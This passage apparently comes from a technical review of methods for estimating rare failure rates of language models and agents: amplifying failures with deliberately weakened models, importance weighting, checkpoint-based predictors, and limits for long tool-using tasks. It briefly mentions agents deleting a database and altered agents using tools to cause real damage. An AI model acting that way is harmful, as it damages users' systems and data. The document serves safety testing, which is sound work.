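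The method also gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after collecting direct counts for a case where extrapolation would have given estimates 11 times too high for one version and 71 times too high for the other. The rule is sensible, but it needs testing on new cases.

### Altered models and weaker agents

The output methods resemble learning from weaker agents because both get failures from a model that fails more often. The humanoid's weaker agents were a by-product of training and only helped to choose starting poses. In the language-model studies, the tester usually builds the weaker model for testing, and this model generates the test responses. The original model only has to compute how probable those responses were.

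This requires the next-token probabilities of both models, which developers have but outside testers of a commercial model often don't. The method of Kim and colleagues needs only prompts and answers, just as that of Uesato and colleagues needed only starting conditions and outcomes.

None of the language-model studies described here trains a failure predictor on the prompts and outcomes of earlier checkpoints. Reichherzer and colleagues come closest, because they used earlier checkpoints. For the complete functions, M and N were an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same training run, such as steps 6 and 8. But they used each pair to amplify failures on a fixed prompt, not to predict which prompts were dangerous. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning could keep the records needed to train such a predictor, since each attempt has a prompt, a checkpoint and a score.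 It remains to be tested whether dangerous prompts carry over between checkpoints as well as dangerous poses did.

The tester could also combine such a predictor with an altered model. For each prompt x, a nearly ideal altered model would give a weighted outcome close to f\*(x) every time, so the tester should then choose prompts in proportion to their risk rather than its square root.

### Long tasks with tools

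These results don't yet extend to agents that work on long tasks with tools. Yang and colleagues cite agents that might delete a database as motivation, but the longest responses in their study have 50 tokens. In the study by Reichherzer and colleagues, models wrote functions with median lengths of 17 to 91 tokens and ran no tools while writing them. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to conversations with several turns but didn't test it on them.

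As with longer episodes, longer responses make the weights more unequal. If errors are independent, the earlier formula implies that the error at each token must be about 14 times smaller for a 10,000-token response than for a 50-token response to keep the same effective share of samples. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens avoids much of this problem, but helps only if the early tokens largely determine whether the task fails.

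Tools don't necessarily make the importance weights harder to compute. If a search engine or program responds to an action the same way whichever model takes it, the probabilities of its responses cancel. The tools still add randomness that the tester doesn't control. The tester also has to isolate them, because an agent altered to fail more often could use them to do real damage.

Outcomes also become harder to judge. If an agent fails once in a million tasks and an automatic judge wrongly reports a failure in one of every 100,000 safe tasks, about ten of every eleven failures reported in a random test are false. Importance weights can't correct these errors, because the tester relies on the judge to decide which outcomes count as failures.
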